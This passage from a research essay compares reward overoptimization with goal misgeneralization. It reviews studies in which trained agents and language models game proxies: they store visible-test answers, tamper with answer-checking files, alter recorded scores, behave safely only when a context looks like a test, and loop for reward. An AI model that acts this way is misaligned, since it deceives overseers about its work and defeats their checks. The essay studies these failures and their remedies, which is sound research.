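Some other cases depend more on what the researchers chose to call the true reward. In the glucose environment, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward was the patient's expected costs, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network's treatment. In the COVID environment, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell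 because it also included the political harm of imposing restrictions before people could see a reason for them.

The researchers also varied capability in other ways. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the same kind of proxy had done no harm when they varied network size. Finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic environment, and more testing for infection lowered it slightly in the COVID environment. These last two experiments show that a more capable policy can be worse, but the proxy reward hardly changed in them, whereas in the usual picture of overoptimization it keeps rising.

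Larger networks did not always do worse. In Riverraid with the added penalty for shooting, they shot less but survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their game scores rose. Some agents, however, found a bug that let them survive without really playing.

### Why a drop can be abrupt

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt drops phase transitions, because the policy's behaviour changes qualitatively at a certain network size. The decline in the toy example is gradual because its policy can only move x a little at a time. A drop can be sudden when a policy switches from one strategy to a distinct one.

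Suppose a policy with capability c can either do the task properly, for a proxy reward and a true reward of 5 + c each, or use an exploit, for a proxy reward of 4c − 10 and a true reward of 0. Training favours whichever strategy earns more proxy reward. At c = 4, this is the proper strategy, and both rewards are 9. At c = 6, the exploit earns a proxy reward of 14 and the proper strategy only 11, so the true reward falls to 0. An evaluator who measured both rewards up to c = 4 would see them rise together and stay equal. An evaluator who watched only the proxy as capability increased further would see it start to rise faster, which would look like an improvement.

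Checking the correlation between proxy and true rewards would not reliably have given a warning either. The researchers ran each policy 30 times and compared the two rewards. The correlation was usually positive, even for fully trained policies that had exploited the proxy, and the main exception was the average-speed proxy. The correlation can be positive despite the failure because it is measured across runs of a single policy, while the failure appears when different policies are compared.

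They also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had already judged acceptable. A detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. One detector scored 89% on traffic at the bottleneck but only 45% in the COVID environment, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. These figures are rough because each test set contained only 10 to 23 policies.

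The abrupt drops occurred between networks that the researchers had trained separately, so they do not show that a network would change this suddenly during a single training run. A developer could still test the larger network before using it, but could not infer its behaviour from a small network's good results.

### Does greater capability make exploitation worse?

Later results are more mixed. Gao and colleagues found that two sizes of language model overoptimized their reward models by similar amounts, and in some newer studies, stronger models exploited their tests less.

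*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The written specification required each program's features to work together, but the tests the agents could see checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. The reward hacking gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps. Larger tasks produced larger gaps, with the worst gap rising from 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines to 100 for programs over 25,000 lines.

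The gap probably includes many honest mistakes. A program can fail the hidden tests because the agent could not get its features to work together, and stronger models should make fewer such mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also found deliberate exploits, including a program that stored the answers to the visible tests. But the smaller gaps of stronger models are better evidence of greater competence than of a weaker tendency to exploit a proxy.

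The agents also searched at run time, repeatedly revising programs to pass more of the visible tests. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less exploitation in larger models. It reports that a better reward design helped too, but that 11.9% of cases remained even with that design, clean data and a 32-billion-parameter model.

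These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues if capability makes a policy better both at the intended task and at finding exploits. The outcome then depends on which of these abilities had limited the policy. Stopping a car at the right moment to speed up the highway seems to require a fairly capable network. Storing the answers to some tests is much easier than writing an operating system, but a stronger model may no longer need to store them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which put detectable exploits into text-based games, found that most models used them more often as the games became harder. On this view, a developer who moves to a stronger model and also gives it harder tasks may see no drop in exploit use.

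### A gridworld study of larger language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested the effect of training more directly. They converted a set of small grid environments from 2017 into text and used them to train four language models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task. They trained each model on an observed reward and also recorded a hidden reward that reflected what a designer would want.

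In one environment, a boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles and should complete laps of a track. Models of every size learned to move back and forth over one arrow. At 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, observed reward reached about 22 while hidden reward ended near 0, out of a possible 50 or so. In another environment, a shortcut reduces observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The trained models took the shortcut. Observed reward was about 25 and hidden reward about 10 for most of the 7-billion-parameter runs, and they were about 40 and 25 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

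Çağatan and Zhao emphasize that training created a gap between the proxy and hidden rewards that the original models did not have. But training also raised the hidden reward, which started between −23 and −29 in the boat environment and at −50 or lower in the supervisor environment. So the models improved on both rewards. The policies settled on an exploit and improved much less than their proxy suggests, but the results do not show overoptimization in the sense of a falling true objective.

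The researchers tried to fix this with finer feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a bonus for varied output. None of these removed the exploits, which is not very surprising because all of them help a policy find more reward. A larger model that completed laps without any training on the task earned an observed reward of about 24, compared with 22 for the looping models. Even a policy that explored well would therefore gain little observed reward by completing laps instead of looping.

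When the observed reward matched the intended goal, the results were better but still mixed. Training succeeded at every size in an environment that tested models on a changed layout. In another environment, most models learned to walk into water, which ended the game quickly and avoided further penalties for wasted steps.

### New situations and greater competence

In a new situation, the failure depends on what the policy has already learned, so it can occur without further selection. It can be hard to foresee because a policy can pass a test for the wrong reason. One of the grid environments tests whether an agent avoids a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large reasoning model, got nearly the highest possible hidden reward there. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose. The score is therefore weak evidence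 of what the model would do once it understood the tile, though an evaluator who saw only the score might conclude that the model accepts interruption.

Greater competence can make such failures worse, because a more skilful system achieves the wrong goal more often and in more situations. In CoinRun the effect is small. An agent that gets better at avoiding enemies will reach the end of more levels, but it still misses only one coin in each. Greater competence would matter more in an agent that used up resources or affected other people by pursuing the wrong goal.

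Competence can also help a system work out what its designers want. In the boat environment, where nobody told the models what the task was, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got a hidden reward of 48, while a version of the same size without the long reasoning got −9. Telling this second version to complete laps raised its reward only to 22. But a model may notice a problem without correcting it. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, observed in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth, but continued to do so.

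So neither kind of failure simply gets worse with capability. A more capable system usually does more damage if it has a given wrong goal, but it may be less likely to acquire that goal. There are too few experiments to show which effect is usually larger.

### Exploits that carry over to new tasks

Step 4 also omits a mixed case, in which a policy learns an exploit through selection on a proxy and then uses that exploit in tasks it was not trained on.

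In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer into a program and can also tamper with the files that define the puzzle and check the answer. The proxy reward depends on whether the check passes, and the true reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

The researchers trained eight models directly on the proxy reward, and only two learned to cheat. They then trained models that had not learned to cheat to imitate about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the check, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. The models still hardly ever cheated after this imitation training. But several learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement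 learning, and one with 7 billion parameters ended up cheating in 96% of its attempts. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat.

The experiment selected on the proxy twice, first when the researchers filtered the solutions and again during reinforcement learning. Turner argues that limited exploration keeps policies from reaching many sources of reward, and most of the unmodified models fit this. For other models, a few examples changed the outcome. In some runs the models switched from correct solutions to cheating, so the true reward fell as the proxy rose.

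Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems with some visible and some hidden tests. They report that models which had learned to cheat on the puzzle also wrote programs that exploited the visible tests. Another language model classified which programs were cheating, so the result depends partly on its judgement.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined transfer across four environments with different loopholes. A model could exploit one by behaving safely only when the context looked like a test, another by satisfying an automatic metric without doing the task well, a third by altering its recorded score, and the fourth by overrating its own answers when it assessed them. Models often learned to use these loopholes, sometimes while their ordinary performance scores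 stayed the same or improved.

The learned strategies transferred to other tasks in what the paper calls "structured but limited ways". They could also pass from a capable model to models trained on its outputs. In several cases, they were harder to remove when learned through reinforcement learning than through imitation. This is evidence that some exploits generalize beyond the task where they were learned, but that learning one does not necessarily lead to all the others.

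Denison and colleagues' experiment supports a similar conclusion, since their model only rarely moved from simpler gaming to changing its own reward. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that neither retraining the model to stop gaming nor training it to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. It also cautions that the researchers built an artificial sequence of increasingly gameable tasks, which might not arise in normal training.

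*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides evidence from more ordinary training. It compares four pairs of publicly available models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which included mathematics and coding. The eight test settings included a sales assistant that could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale, and a customer service agent that could improve its ratings by asking only satisfied customers. In every pair, the later model exploited its instructions more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Across the pairs, the average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

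Exploits learned in coding would produce this pattern if they carried over weakly to other work. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues do not know whether these models had found exploits in training, and they suggest that harmless reasoning might have generalized in the same way. Some earlier models also lacked the skill to complete the more complicated tasks by any means, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill.

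Cheating remains common in leading systems. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected it more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup.

If a policy carries an exploit over to a new task, that isn't overoptimization in the new task, because nothing there has selected for the exploit. As with hard-coded test results, whether it looks like goal misgeneralization depends on whether it still earns a high reward. A policy may also carry over something broader than a particular exploit. In Højmark and colleagues' study, a model that had learned to tamper with tests became more responsive to its grader's supposed preferences in programming style.

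### Which remedies work

Remedies for overoptimization change the proxy or how strongly it is used for selection, while the main remedy for goal misgeneralization is more varied training.

| Remedy | Higher capability on the same proxy | New situation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on KL divergence | Slows or stops the decline | Little direct effect |
| Early stopping | Works if someone measures the true objective | Little direct effect |
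| New reward data or a repaired reward | Corrects the cause | Helps if the reward is also wrong there |
| More varied training situations | Little effect if they all reward the exploit | Corrects the cause if the reward is right |

A limit on KL divergence applies only to the inputs that occur in training. A policy can change its behaviour on other types of input without using up any of the limit. Staying close to a sensible starting policy in training might still preserve sensible behaviour elsewhere, but the limit does not guarantee it. The limit also has to be strict enough to prevent exploits on the training inputs. Çağatan and Zhao used a small KL penalty throughout training, and their models still learned the exploits.

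Early stopping requires a measure of the true objective, and abrupt drops make the timing harder. In the example with two strategies, a developer who tested at c = 4 and again at c = 6 would find that the true reward had already fallen to 0, but could still go back to the c = 4 version. Before the situation changes, early and late versions may pass the same tests equally well, so the developer can't use those tests to decide when to stop.

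Correcting the reward works when someone can identify the fault. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents on a mixture of tasks, found that in one early run, 42.84% of the rewarded attempts in one set of coding environments had exploited access to existing solutions. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files. They also tightened a lenient grader elsewhere in the training, and training then remained stable for the next 100 steps. These fixes are encouraging, but they addressed known faults. New comparisons from human raters would help only if the raters could recognize the bad results. The benefit Gao and colleagues derived for repeated retraining remains a prediction.

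Varied situations helped in CoinRun because the reward was correct, but in the boat environment, more tracks would just offer more arrows to move back and forth over. The adversarial search that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose does not require developers to know the wrong goal in advance, but before deployment they must be able to train in situations that distinguish that goal from the intended one. The researchers also mention an alternative, a system that recognizes unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.

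The mixed case requires developers to act earlier, because once a policy has learned an exploit, fixing the test it learned from may not stop it from using the exploit on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues' results suggest that developers should check imitation data with something better than the proxy. Instructions can also help, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that forbidding an exploit reduced it substantially without eliminating it.

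### Are the failures milder or easier to see?

Someone who accepts step 4 might find it reassuring, even if it is too simple. If learned policies fail by goal misgeneralization more often than by overoptimization, their failures might be less extreme and easier to notice.

The first hope has some merit. A finished policy that neither searches nor seeks reward does not change after training, whereas a planner with a similar error can find worse options when it has more computing power. The policy's failure therefore seems more limited, which matters if a developer can choose between the two.

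But this limit applies to what the policy tries to obtain, not to the harm it does. A policy can misgeneralize its goal while remaining fully competent, and copies of it may meet the same new situation in many places at once. The kind of failure is also a poor guide to its severity. The summarizer that writes overlong summaries has overoptimized a proxy but does little harm. An agent that follows the wrong partner or deletes the wrong files could do much more harm without reaching an extreme value of anything.

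It is also unclear whether goal misgeneralization is easier to detect than overoptimization. A developer who keeps measuring the reward while the model is in use will usually notice goal misgeneralization, whereas a monitor that relies on the proxy will count overoptimization as success. But overoptimization normally happens in situations where developers are already collecting outputs, which they can check before releasing the model. Goal misgeneralization may not appear until someone tries the right new situation, and many systems receive no reward signal after release.

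The difference is mostly in whether developers can detect a failure with an independent measure of the goal during training or with tests that separate the intended goal from its likely substitutes. A carried-over exploit can escape both checks because it may first appear in an untested task and still score highly on the test it exploits.
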